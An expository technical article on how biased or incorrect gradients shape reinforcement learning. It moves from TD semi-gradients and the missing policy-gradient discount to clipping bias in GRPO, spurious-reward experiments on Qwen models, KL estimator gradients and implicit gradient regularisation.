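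Minimising the squared Bellman error alone would give the right answer, but its gradient is hard to estimate. The gradient is proportional to E[δ] E[∇δ], a product of two averages. A single observed step gives δ∇δ, which has a different average when δ and ∇δ depend on the same random next state. Baird fixed this by drawing two independent next states from the same state, one for each factor. At the correct values, a single step from A to B pushes B's value down, because B is worth more than A. With two draws, when B is used for the gradient, the error comes from C half the time and pushes B's value up by the same amount, so the changes cancel on average.

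This is the double-sampling problem. A robot that has already moved usually cannot return to A and draw again, although a simulator can. The problem disappears in a deterministic environment, because both draws would be the same.

The full gradient works less well when an agent acts very frequently in a noisy environment. Kobeissi and Bach divide the TD error by the length of the time step, so that the Bellman error doesn't shrink to zero along with the steps. The variance of the scaled TD error then grows in inverse proportion to the step length, so acting 1,000 times a second instead of ten makes it about 100 times as large. In the limit, the loss stays finite only if every state has the same value, so the full gradient can converge only to a constant. They prove that TD learning still converges to a useful answer if the network is linear in its parameters and the time steps shrink on a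 suitable schedule.

### Information that flows one way

In the three-state example, the average TD update for A is (B + C)/2 − A, which rises by ½ for each unit added to B. The update for B is ½(1 − B), which doesn't depend on A. These two rates would be equal if the TD update were the gradient of a loss, so it is a non-conservative field. The asymmetry is useful here because we can learn about A's value from B's, but nothing new in the reverse direction.

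In general, TD learning does not follow the gradient of any known objective, which long made the method difficult to extend, according to *A Generalized Projected Bellman Error* (2021). However, Kobeissi and Bach show that it does minimise a function for one class of physical systems, in which the noise has constant strength and the state drifts along the gradient of a potential.

One-way flow can also make learning much faster. For example, suppose a chain of ten states ends with a reward of 1, with no discounting and every value starting at 0. If TD learning updates all the states at once with a learning rate of 1, the last state's value is correct after one sweep, the one before it after two, and the whole chain after ten. The full gradient also pulls later values back towards earlier ones. Even at its best fixed learning rate, it needs more than 400 sweeps to bring the first state's value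 within 1% of the correct one. Slow learning is a common complaint about Baird's method, and *An Emphatic Approach to the Problem of Off-policy Temporal-Difference Learning* (2015) mentions both this and the method's need for double sampling.

### When the semi-gradient diverges

Now suppose a network has one parameter w and gives two states the values w and 2w. The first state always leads to the second, all rewards are zero, and training updates only the first state. The correct parameter is w = 0. The TD error is 2γw − w = (2γ − 1)w, so the two updates are

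- semi-gradient: w becomes [1 + η(2γ − 1)]w
- full gradient: w becomes [1 − η(2γ − 1)²]w.

If γ is greater than ½, the semi-gradient moves w away from zero at every step. With γ = 0.9 and η = 0.1, w grows by 8% per step, to about 2,200 times its original size after 100 steps. The full gradient shrinks w by 6.4% per step, to about a thousandth of its original size over the same 100 steps. The semi-gradient fails because raising the first state's value by 1 also raises its target by 2γ, which is more than 1, so each update widens the gap between the value and its target.

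A common safeguard is to compute the targets with a frozen copy of the network and refresh the copy occasionally. In this example, this only slows the divergence. If the copy has parameter w₀, training moves w towards 2γw₀, so with γ = 0.9, w grows by up to 80% between refreshes.

The example depends on never updating the second state. An agent following its policy would reach the second state after every visit to the first, and would update it too. If the episode then ended, that update would subtract 4ηw from w. This outweighs the growth from the first state's update for any discount, so w would shrink to zero. In off-policy learning, an agent learns about one policy from data that another policy collected, so it typically updates states in different proportions than the policy it is learning about would visit them.

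Nota and Thomas (2020), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, recall the classic result that on-policy TD learning converges under standard conditions when its predictions are linear in the parameters. Its error is then at most a fixed multiple of the smallest error possible with the given features, where the multiple depends on the discount. With nonlinear networks, TD learning can diverge even on-policy.

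### Lower loss, worse policy

Modern agents often learn Q(s, a), the value of taking action a in state s, and choose the action with the highest value. Q-learning uses the target r + γ max Q(s′, a′), where the maximum is over the next action a′. Its neural-network version, deep Q-learning, almost always uses the semi-gradient.

Yin, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *An Experimental Comparison Between Temporal Difference and Residual Gradient with Neural Network*, compared the semi-gradient with the full gradient on four small tasks. They chose deterministic tasks to avoid the double-sampling problem, trained on all the data at every step, and started both methods from the same weights. The semi-gradient earned more reward on all four tasks.

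In the simplest task, an agent crosses a grid to reach a goal. Its reward is +1 at the goal, −1 at a trap, and −0.01 for each step. Training with the full gradient produced a bad policy in 38 of 80 runs, while training with the semi-gradient never did. In one pair of runs, the semi-gradient produced a good policy with a loss of about 10⁻⁵, while the full gradient produced a bad one despite reaching a loss of about 10⁻⁹.

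The full gradient reached its low loss by giving every ordinary state a value of about −0.2. With γ = 0.95, this satisfies the Bellman equation for ordinary steps, since −0.01 + 0.95 × (−0.2) = −0.2, but no state looks better than any other, so the values can't guide the policy. The reward of +1 should break this tie, but the full gradient cancelled its effect by lowering the value of the goal state itself to −1.26, because 1 + 0.95 × (−1.26) is also about −0.2. The dropped term makes this possible because it moves the target to fit the prediction. When Yin, Luo and colleagues trained a network with that term alone, the traps ended up with the highest values and the goal with the lowest.

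An agent earns nothing after an episode ends, so the value of the goal state should be 0. Most implementations fix it at 0, but this experiment left it unconstrained. The result is therefore partly evidence of a flaw in the loss, which omitted this constraint. It still shows that the two updates lead to different solutions among those that fit the data, because the semi-gradient did not exploit the missing constraint.

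Cart Pole, in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, gave a similar result. The full gradient had a lower average loss than the semi-gradient (0.017 versus 0.138), but it produced worse policies. In nine of ten runs, it gave the states after a fall higher values than the agent would earn by keeping the pole up forever. The semi-gradient's values were also inaccurate, at about −30 for states just before a fall when the real penalty was only −5, but they ranked the actions correctly, which is all a policy needs.

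Yin, Luo and colleagues also took a network that the full gradient had trained to a bad solution and continued training it with the semi-gradient. The loss jumped at first, and then the network found a good policy. The full gradient did somewhat better in a more usual setup for Cart Pole, with small batches and data from the agent's own behaviour. Its state values were in the range for a good policy in three of 20 runs, compared with all 20 for the semi-gradient. These tasks are tiny by current standards, and a fairer test would fix the terminal values and tune each method's learning rate.

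### The case for minimising the Bellman error

The full gradient still has supporters, mainly because it cannot diverge as the semi-gradient can. *Deep Residual Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that full-gradient updates converge to a local minimum under mild conditions, even with nonlinear networks and off-policy data. That work combined residual updates with a standard control algorithm, and Yin, Luo and colleagues note that this improved performance in some environments.

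Lee and Yang (2026), in *Bellman Residual Minimization for Control*, extend the theory from evaluating a fixed policy to finding the best one. Their loss is

f = ½ Σ (E[r + γ max Q(s′, a′)] − Q(s, a))²,

where the sum covers all states and actions. The maximum makes the loss nonconvex and gives it sharp corners. They nevertheless prove that a suitable descent method reaches a stationary point when Q is linear in its parameters, a case in which the usual alternatives may not converge. If a table stores each Q-value separately, the only stationary point is the optimal Q. A smoothed version of the maximum even gives convergence at an exponential rate to the solution of the smoothed problem.

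They also prove that a low loss guarantees a good policy. For every state and action, the policy that follows the learned Q earns a return within

(2√2 γ/(1 − γ)) √f

of the best possible. With γ = 0.95, this is about 54√f, so a loss of 10⁻⁷ would leave the policy within 0.02 of the best.

The grid experiment is consistent with this bound because the bound includes the error at every state, while the experiment left out the terminal states. With no further reward, the Bellman equation requires the goal's value to equal 0.95 times itself, but the value is −1.26 and 0.95 × (−1.26) is −1.20. This error alone adds 0.002 to f and raises the bound to 2.4, which is more than the difference between reaching the goal and falling into a trap.

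The guarantee is correct but hard to use, because it needs data on every state and action, as well as the average over next states, which brings back double sampling. Lee and Yang cite a 2022 study by Fujimoto and colleagues, which found that the Bellman error can fall without the values becoming more accurate, because errors cancel and incomplete data allow many solutions. They also concede that their approach is often less efficient in practice. When values are stored in a table, their general descent method is slower than value iteration, the standard method that repeatedly replaces each value with its target.

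Semi-gradient and full-gradient updates are both still used for learning from fixed datasets. *Dual RL* (Sikchi, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) showed that many recent methods solve related optimisation problems, some with semi-gradients and others with full gradients. The paper also introduces one new method of each kind. The full gradients in the paper belong to objectives other than the squared Bellman error, so their success doesn't show that minimising Baird's loss works well.

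### A proof of convergence, to a different answer

*On the Convergence of Semi-Gradient TD* (Settai, Kozuno and Ito, October 2026) proved that semi-gradient learning can be stable in a nonlinear network whose features change during training. The proof is for a two-layer network with infinitely many units, trained with random noise of strength τ added to the updates and a penalty on large weights.

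The argument first treats the target as fixed, which makes learning ordinary regression. The noise and the penalty together then pull the parameters towards a unique solution at a rate ρτ, where ρ measures how quickly the noisy process settles. In reality the target moves as the parameters change, and the constant L measures how strongly it responds. If ρτ > L, the parameters approach the solution for the current target faster than changes in the target can move that solution. The gap between the current loss and the lowest loss for that target then shrinks at least as fast as e^(−2(ρτ − L)t), and training converges to a single point.

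That point solves the problem with the noise and the penalty included, not the original Bellman equation, and the two solutions can differ greatly. In a version of the two-state example, the first step has a reward of −0.8 and the second state is worth 2. With γ = 0.9, the correct parameter is w = 1, since −0.8 + 0.9 × 2 = 1. The plain semi-gradient update moves w away from this value. Adding a penalty that subtracts ηw at each step changes the update to η(−0.8 − 0.2w), which makes training stable but converges to w = −4, a value with the wrong sign.

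Settai and colleagues bound this kind of error when the data come from the policy under evaluation, which the example rules out. If the network can represent the correct values, the root-mean-square error is at most

√(τD/(1 − γ)),

where D measures how far the parameters that give the correct values are from a bell curve centred on zero. A lower τ tends to reduce the error, but it also makes the condition ρτ > L harder to meet. They extend the convergence proof to a form of off-policy Q-learning. Ordinary deep agents have more layers, finite width and no deliberate noise of this kind, so the proof identifies one way to stabilise the semi-gradient but does not explain why those agents usually train successfully.

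### The discount that policy gradients leave out

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly by making actions with high returns more likely. Let ψₜ be the gradient of the logarithm of the probability of the action at step t, and let Qₜ be the expected discounted return from that action onward. The policy gradient theorem states that the gradient of the expected discounted return is

E[Σₜ γᵗψₜQₜ].

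Most implementations leave out the factor γᵗ and follow E[Σₜ ψₜQₜ], although they keep the discount inside Qₜ. They do so because the agent's behavior late in an episode would barely affect the exact gradient. With γ = 0.99, for example, the factor is 0.007 at step 500.

Nota and Thomas asked whether the usual update is the gradient of some other objective. They rewrote it as

Σₛ d(s)∇V(s),

where V(s) is the discounted value of state s, and d(s) is the probability of starting in s plus (1 − γ) times the expected number of later visits. These visits depend on the policy, but the update doesn't differentiate d. Like TD learning, it treats as a constant something that the parameters affect.

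Their counterexample has two states. In the first, the agent continues with probability p₁ or ends the episode. In the second, it earns a reward of 1 with probability p₂ or gets nothing. Each probability is a sigmoid of its own parameter, θ₁ or θ₂, and p₁′ and p₂′ are the slopes of these sigmoids. The usual update is

(γp₁′p₂, p₁p₂′).

The first entry of the update changes by γp₁′p₂′ per unit of θ₂, and the second by p₁′p₂′ per unit of θ₁. These rates differ for any γ below 1, so the update is not the gradient of any function. The first entry matches the gradient of the discounted return, and the second matches that of the undiscounted return. The mismatch does no harm here because both entries are positive and both returns increase.

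In another example, the same kind of update leads to the worst possible policy. An agent makes two choices, but a single parameter sets the probability p of choosing the first action in each.

- The first choice earns 1 for the first action and −1 for the second.
- The second choice earns −2 for the first action and 2 for the second. One step later, the agent receives 100 if it took the first action and −100 if it took the second.

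Always taking the first action earns 99 in total, and always taking the second earns −99. With γ = 0, the updates are as follows, each multiplied by p(1 − p).

| Update | From the first choice | From the second choice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual policy gradient | 2 | −4 | −2 |
| Gradient of the discounted return | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Gradient of the undiscounted return | 2 | 196 | 198 |

Both exact gradients raise p, but the usual update lowers it at every step. The policy therefore approaches always taking the second action, which is the worst policy for both objectives. The usual update uses only immediate rewards, like the discounted objective, but gives the second choice full weight, like the undiscounted one.

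A discount of 0 is extreme, and in this short task any γ above 0.01 would reverse the result. But the same problem occurs at ordinary discounts in longer tasks. With γ = 0.99, it occurs if 1,000 steps separate each reward from the next, because discounting then shrinks a reward of 100 to 0.004. The example also needs one parameter to control both choices, which happens whenever an agent can't tell two states apart or a network generalises between them.

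Nota and Thomas then checked all eight policy-gradient algorithms in a popular software library. None explicitly included the factor γᵗ. Only one of the eight original papers acknowledged leaving it out, and two made false statements about the gradient. An October 2026 revision of their paper adds that the theorem does not automatically cover the complete algorithms, several of which reuse old data, rescale the update or include extra terms.

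### A biased gradient of the undiscounted return

Practitioners usually care about the total reward, such as the final score in a game, and discount only to make learning easier. Suppose an episode has 1,000 steps and each reward carries independent noise with a variance of 1. The return from the start then has a variance of 1,000 without discounting and about 50 with γ = 0.99. If the goal is total reward, omitting the missing factor is correct, because the gradient of the undiscounted return doesn't contain it either. The bias comes only from the discount inside Qₜ.

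Nota (2022), in *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods*, made this precise. The undiscounted return J equals Σₛ d(s)V(s) for any discount, and the product rule splits its gradient into two parts:

∇J = Σₛ d(s)∇V(s) + Σₛ V(s)∇d(s).

The first part is the usual update, so the second is the bias. The starting probabilities do not depend on the policy, and the rest of d(s) contains the factor 1 − γ, so the length of the bias is at most a constant times 1 − γ. If γ rises towards 1 at least as fast as the learning rate falls towards 0, the bias shrinks to 0 and training reaches a point where the gradient of J is zero, as it would with the exact gradient.

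This result justifies the usual update better than the claim that it follows the discounted objective, and it explains why high discounts tend to be safer. It is less reassuring for a fixed discount, because the constant in Nota's bound grows with the number of states and the length of the episode. Even γ = 0.99 can leave a large bias in a long task, as the example with delayed rewards shows. The proof also does not show that discounting improves the final policy, which would require the reduction in noise to outweigh the bias. Nota and Thomas consider the practical success of these methods, especially in tasks that end, still unexplained.

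## What do biased updates teach language models in reinforcement learning?

Most open reasoning models rely on reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, according to *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies (Gupta and Joshi, 2026). These methods usually give one reward for a whole response and apply it equally to every token, so they have no discount to leave out of the gradient. Their bias comes mainly from ratio clipping, which removes a token's gradient once an update has changed its probability too much. Some models improve at mathematics even when the rewards are random, and researchers disagree about whether the bias from clipping is the reason.

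### Scoring a group of responses

The policy here is the language model itself, which assigns a probability to every possible next token. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples a group of responses to each problem. A checker gives each response a reward of 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 if not. The response's advantage is then

A = (reward − group average) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

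If 4 of 16 responses are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct response then has an advantage of 1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. Training makes the tokens of the correct responses more likely and those of the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 responses receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the older method that GRPO builds on, estimates advantages with a learned value function instead.

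Generating responses is slow, so training usually makes several updates with each batch. After the first update, the model is no longer the one that wrote the responses. The importance ratio ρ measures the change for each token:

ρ = (token's probability now) / (token's probability when sampled).

PPO and GRPO both maximise the average over tokens of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A),

where clip moves ρ to the nearest value in the range and ε is usually 0.2. The gradient for a token is ρA times the gradient of its log-probability, except in two cases where it is zero:

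- A is positive and ρ is already above 1.2;
- A is negative and ρ is already below 0.8.

Weighting by ρ corrects for using responses from an older version of the model. Clipping makes the update biased again, because it ignores some tokens that the model could still learn from to raise the average reward.

With an upper limit of 1.2 on the ratio of new to old probability, a token with a probability of 0.5 can gain 0.1 before its gradient disappears, but a token at 0.01 can gain only 0.002. The limit resets with each batch, so the gains compound, but a token that rises by 20% per batch still needs 22 batches to get from 0.01 to 0.5. A token above 0.83 never reaches the limit, because its probability cannot exceed 1.

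*Beyond Euclidean Clipping* (Cai, Guo and colleagues, 2026) argues that ratio clipping makes models stop exploring, because the probabilities of rare but useful tokens rise too slowly. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, raises the upper limit on the ratio of new to old probability to 1.28, but a token at 0.01 can still reach only 0.0128. Cai and colleagues instead allow a relative change proportional to 1/√p, where p is the token's old probability. For example, a token at 0.01 can then reach 0.024, while one at 0.8 can reach about 0.92, instead of 0.96 under the standard limit of 1.2. This method improved on GRPO's score on the 2024 AIME, a school mathematics competition, by up to 60% in relative terms, which suggests that ordinary ratio clipping discards useful signal along with noise.

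### Learning from random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct rewards with worse and worse ones. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model already specialised for mathematics, for 300 steps. Each step used 16 responses to each of 64 problems and made eight updates. The table shows gains over the starting accuracy of 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems.

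| What earned a reward of 1 | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The answer the original model gave most often | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Any response, with a probability of ½ | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 |

GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so when rewards are random, every response has an average advantage of zero, whether or not it is correct. Without clipping, the average gradient is also zero. The random-reward result therefore can't be explained by the fact that many of the rewarded responses were correct.

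The result also did not depend on rewarding half of the responses. Rewarding each response with a probability of 0.001, 0.3 or 0.7 led to gains of 15 to 20 points, though at different speeds. At 0.001, only about one problem in each batch of 64 has a rewarded response, so the others contribute nothing.

In the other model families, Llama and OLMo, random rewards had little effect or made the models worse, while correct rewards clearly improved OLMo. On the 2025 AIME, which was written after all the models' training data was collected, rewards other than the correct one changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

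### Does clipping amplify old habits?

Shao and colleagues point out that clipping makes the average gradient nonzero even when the rewards are random. When the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one is between 0.8 and 1.2, the pushes from positive and negative advantages cancel on average. Above 1.2, clipping removes the upward push from positive advantages but keeps the downward push from negative ones, so the average push is downward. Below 0.8, clipping removes the downward push instead, so the average push is upward.

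Clipping pulls every token back towards its old probability, but not equally. It pushes a token that started at 0.02 back down once its probability passes 0.024. It never pushes down a token that started at 0.85, because the ratio of its new probability to its old one cannot reach 1.2, but it still pushes that token up if its probability falls below 0.68. Shao and colleagues therefore propose that clipping strengthens whatever the model already tends to do.

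Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python in 65% of its responses, although it could not run the code and had to make up the output. Its answers were correct 61% of the time with code and 28% without. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share of responses with code to 95.6%. If both accuracies had stayed the same, this shift would have raised overall accuracy by about 10 percentage points, half of the observed gain.

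Direct interventions support part of this account. Making every response begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised Qwen2.5-Math's accuracy by 15.0 points without training. It lowered the accuracy of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct by 21.6 points, so strengthening the habit of using code would not help every model. Rewarding responses that avoided obvious repetition also helped Qwen2.5-Math, which suggests that using code was not the only useful habit.

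Clipping's role is less certain. Shao and colleagues removed it in three ways: switching it off in the software, using larger minibatches, and generating fewer responses at a time. In the last two, the model is updated only once per batch, so ρ is always 1 and clipping never acts. Runs with clipping improved consistently, while runs without it did not improve on average.

However, the runs with one update per batch also made only an eighth as many updates, so their models would have changed less in any case. The runs with clipping switched off kept all eight updates, and some of them reached high accuracy by chance, which shows that random rewards can sometimes produce a large gain without clipping.

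In the first version of their paper, from June 2025, Shao and colleagues left the exact mechanism to future work. In the abstract of the February 2026 revision, they present clipping bias as the explanation and warn that large gains on Qwen models may not reflect "genuine capability improvements".

### Leaked problems and weak baselines

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had already seen the MATH-500 test. When they gave it the first 60% of each problem, it reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time and answered 53.6% of the incomplete problems correctly. Llama3.1-8B reproduced 3.8% and answered 2.4% correctly. On a newer test from May 2025, Qwen reproduced none of the problems and answered only 2% correctly.

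They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on randomly generated arithmetic expressions, which cannot have leaked into its earlier training data. Correct rewards steadily improved accuracy, while random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) similarly hypothesises that random rewards lead Qwen2.5 to retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning.

Leakage makes MATH-500 a poor test for this model, but the arithmetic experiment doesn't prove that leakage caused the gain. Long calculations require exact arithmetic, so a habit that helps with word problems might not help with them. Shao and colleagues also found that the model stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in familiar problems, which it could not do by recalling answers alone.

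Another explanation is that the reported starting accuracy was too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning for language models, including that of Shao and colleagues. Most reported lower accuracy for the model before reinforcement learning than its developers or standardised evaluations had found. In several cases, the model was worse after reinforcement learning than before when properly tested.

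Shao and colleagues' own appendix shows how much the prompt matters. The table gives Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 before any training.

| Prompt | Accuracy | Answers in a readable format |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default | 49.4% | 78.9% |
| "Math Problem" | 55.8% | 72.1% |
| From the Sober evaluation study | 61.6% | 93.1% |
| From the SimpleRL-Zoo study | 63.2% | 85.4% |
| Meaningless Latin placeholder text | 68.8% | 84.1% |

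The placeholder text raised accuracy by 19.4 points, almost as much as 300 steps of training on random rewards. The model trained on random rewards scored 70.8%, only 2 points higher than with the placeholder text, or about one standard error on a test of 500 problems. Most of the gain from random rewards therefore seems to come from an ability the model already had but didn't show with the default prompt. Formatting explains only part of the gain, because the placeholder text raised the share of readable answers by just 5 points. Training on correct rewards raised accuracy to 78.5%, well above the score with any of these prompts.

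### Is the clipping bias too small to matter?

In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with the same model and settings and got the opposite result. Accuracy often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens. They also proved that, at these settings, the unclipped part of the objective is on average at least 17 times as large as the correction from upper clipping. They concluded that the correction is too small to carry a meaningful signal.

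This bound is weaker evidence than the repeated runs because it compares only absolute sizes. With random rewards, the unclipped part averages to zero over many updates, while a bias accumulates. A steady bias of 1 would add up to as much as random noise of size 17 after about 17² = 289 updates, and Shao and colleagues' runs had about 2,400. Clipping could therefore matter even within this bound, although the true bias may be much smaller than the bound allows.

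Chen and colleagues found that clipping affects the policy's entropy, which measures how evenly the policy spreads probability over responses. Under random rewards, entropy fell steadily with clipping and rose without it. Entropy can rise even though the average gradient is zero, because random steps in opposite directions need not change it by equal and opposite amounts. For a policy with two choices, Chen and colleagues show that small random updates lower entropy on average if the more likely choice has a probability below 0.824 and raise it otherwise.

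Lower entropy did not reliably improve accuracy, since accuracy also rose in runs where entropy increased. During training on harder competition problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy fluctuated without improving much. Concentrating probability on the responses a model already favours helps only if those responses are usually correct.

Chen and colleagues also found gains outside the Qwen2.5-Math family. Without clipping, a Llama model trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, then failed when its gradients exploded at around step 150. It also improved with clipping. Leakage could still explain these gains, because Chen and colleagues note that both the model's Llama base and its teacher show signs of having seen MATH-500. They also report that a smaller Qwen2.5-Math model gained little, whereas Shao and colleagues saw it improve after a slow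 start.

Their explanation is that random rewards do less damage to stronger models. If 12 of 16 responses are correct, accurate rewards give the correct ones a combined score of 12 × (1 − 0.75) = 3 above the group average. Random rewards lose all 3 points on average, with a variance of 0.75. If only 8 are correct, the combined score is 4, and random rewards lose all 4 points on average, with a variance of 1. Because the average loss always equals the full score, this explains why accurate models fluctuate less but doesn't explain why they improve.

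### The same rewards for two models

The newest experiment in this dispute, from *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026), kept both the responses and the rewards fixed. It used two versions of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model. The early version comes from the end of general pretraining, and the late one was trained on another 5 billion tokens of higher-quality, more task-focused text. Each version generated a set of responses, and the researchers then trained both versions on each set with identical random rewards. The table shows percent accuracy on synthetic arithmetic problems over 16 runs per row.

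| Author of the responses | Model trained | Start | Best final result | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early version | Early | 2.5 | 9.5 | 0.6 |
| Early version | Late | 13.5 | 80.0 | 4.5 |
| Late version | Early | 2.5 | 14.0 | 2.9 |
| Late version | Late | 13.5 | 57.0 | 13.7 |

The late version gained more from the same data, so neither the quality of the responses nor the number of lucky rewards can fully explain the gains. Leaked answers can't fully explain them either, because the problems are synthetic.

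The best results call for caution, however, because one run in the second row gained 66.5 of the 72 points that the 16 runs gained in total. The other 15 gained less than half a point each on average. The gains in the last row are more widespread, averaging nearly 12 points even without the best run.

In another test, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning. In the best of 32 runs, the accuracy of a somewhat later version of the model rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy never rose above 23%. Neither the questions nor the rewards contained any mathematics to learn from, so training must have made better use of abilities the model already had.

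Gupta and Joshi's review, from October 2026, considers the cause of the gains an open question because the studies differ in their prompts, clipping and models. Theory predicts that learning speed is proportional to

J = 1 − (share of wrong answers accepted) − (share of right answers rejected).

A coin toss accepts half of the wrong answers and rejects half of the right ones, so J = 0 and the model should learn nothing. The review concludes that strong habits from pretraining can make this prediction fail. It also finds that 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used a Qwen model, so the problem may affect much of the field. Both the review and the 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommend random rewards as a standard control. If a new method does no better than the control, its gain is not evidence that the model learned from the method's rewards.

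### When the unbiased KL gradient wins

Many training methods also penalise the model for moving away from its starting version, called the reference. The penalty is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(p/q) over the model's own responses. Here p is the probability that the model gives to a response, and q is the probability that the reference gives to it. Software estimates it token by token, usually with one of two formulas:

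K1 = log(p/q) and K3 = q/p − 1 − log(q/p).

K1 and K3 both estimate the penalty correctly on average, and K3 is less noisy. But an unbiased estimate of the penalty does not guarantee an unbiased gradient. The parameters affect the divergence by changing both the value of the formula for each token and which tokens the model samples. Adding the estimate to the loss captures only the effect on the formula, while subtracting it from the reward captures only the effect on sampling. For K1, the effect on the formula averages to zero, so on average, putting K1 in the reward gives the exact gradient and putting it in the loss gives no penalty.

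For example, suppose a model chooses between two tokens, the first with probability σ(θ), where σ is the sigmoid function, and the reference gives each token a probability of ½. The table shows the average derivative of the penalty with respect to θ, alongside training results from *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025).

| Estimate and position | First token at 0.6 | First token at 0.99 | Training of language models |
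|---|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward (exact) | 0.097 | 0.045 | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | 0 | 0 | Unstable |
| K3 in the reward | −0.003 | −0.44 | Collapsed |
| K3 in the loss (GRPO) | 0.100 | 0.49 | Stable |

When K3 is in the reward, the penalty's gradient has the wrong sign, so it pushes the model away from the reference, and more strongly the further the model moves. GRPO's version has the right sign. It is nearly exact while the model stays close to the reference, but about 11 times too strong when the first token's probability reaches 0.99. In longer responses, it also ignores how each token affects later ones.

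Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems with several penalty strengths. The exact gradient produced better models than the biased gradients did, including GRPO's. The advantage held on mathematics tests and on college-level physics, chemistry and biology questions, which the training did not cover. Testing several strengths makes it less likely that GRPO's version did worse only because its penalty was too strong.

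This result applies when the current model generates every response. In faster systems that generate responses and update the model in parallel, the responses come from older versions of the model, and none of the four options gives an unbiased gradient. KL penalties could still stabilise training in these systems.

### Removing the importance ratio

The importance ratio both corrects each token's gradient and determines when to clip it. Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?*, tested the two roles separately. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with two updates per batch on Countdown, a task in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target.

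Replacing ρ with 1 in the gradient while keeping the clipping rule made almost no difference to stability and only slightly slowed improvement. Removing the clipping rule while keeping ρ made training unstable. Replacing ρ with 1 adds only a little bias. For tokens within the clipping limits, ρ is between 0.8 and 1.2, so the change alters each token's contribution by at most 25%.

Clipping also fails when training makes only one update per batch, because the probability ratio ρ is then always 1 and never gets clipped. In this setting, GRPO improved at first but collapsed during 800-step runs, even with a small KL penalty. Training with the biased, clipped update therefore lasted longer than training with an update that clipping had not biased.

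The size of the updates may explain the collapse better than their direction. Dr. GRPO, a variant that does not divide advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards, stayed stable for 300 steps without clipping. With rewards of 0 and 1, that standard deviation is at most 0.5, so dividing by it at least doubles every advantage. A lower learning rate might therefore prevent the collapse as well as clipping does. Shah and colleagues' stable runs also updated on fresh responses and did not divide by the standard deviation.

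Zhang, Kim and colleagues propose a rule that needs no ratio. It skips any response whose tokens have a typical probability above about 0.86, because small changes to near-certain tokens can alter the policy greatly. The rule stayed stable with one update per batch. In the usual setting, it matched GRPO and cut training time by about 18%, because it does not recompute the old probabilities. Average accuracy on four mathematics tests was 26.0% for one model, compared with 25.5% under GRPO, and 34.0% for another, compared with 33.0%. Both models are from the Qwen2.5 family, whose scores on older mathematics tests can rise even with random rewards, so the stability results on Countdown are the stronger evidence.

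## If training does not follow the stated loss, what does it follow?

Even gradient descent with the exact gradient departs from the continuous path of steepest descent on its loss, because it takes steps of finite length. We can often describe the path it takes as descent on a modified loss, whose gradient fits that path better than the stated loss's gradient does. Some deliberately wrong gradients are also gradients of a different loss, though many are not the gradient of any loss.

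### The modified loss behind finite steps

The gradient flow of a loss f, dw/dt = −∇f(w), is a smooth path that follows the direction of steepest descent at every point. Gradient descent computes that direction only once per step and moves in a straight line until the next step. In *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, Barrett and Dherin (2020) looked for a different flow that passes closer to the actual steps. They used backward error analysis, which finds a modified equation that a step-by-step method solves almost exactly.

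Let F = −∇f, and add a correction, so that dw/dt = F + ηF₁. Following this flow for a time η leads to

w + ηF + η²(F₁ + ½JF) + terms in η³,

where J is the Jacobian of F. The term ½JF appears because F changes along the way. A real step ends at w + ηF, so the bracket has to vanish, which gives F₁ = −½JF. Since J = −∇²f, the matrix of second derivatives with its sign reversed, F₁ equals −½∇²f ∇f, or −¼∇‖∇f‖². The corrected flow is therefore the gradient flow of the modified loss

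f + (η/4)‖∇f‖².

The extra term penalises steep regions even though nobody added it to the loss, so Barrett and Dherin call it implicit gradient regularisation. We can check it on f = ½aw², where a is the curvature and the modified loss is ½aw²(1 + ηa/2). The table shows the factor that multiplies w over one step.

| ηa | Real step | Flow on the stated loss | Flow on the modified loss |
|---|---|---|---|
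| 0.1 | 0.900 | 0.905 | 0.900 |
| 0.2 | 0.800 | 0.819 | 0.803 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.368 | 0.223 |
| 2.5 | −1.5 | 0.082 | 0.004 |

At ηa = 0.2, the modified loss removes most of the error. Halving the step size divides the remaining error by about eight, compared with four for the stated loss. But when ηa exceeds 1, each step jumps over the minimum, which neither flow can do. When ηa exceeds 2, w moves further from the minimum at every step, while both flows still converge to it.

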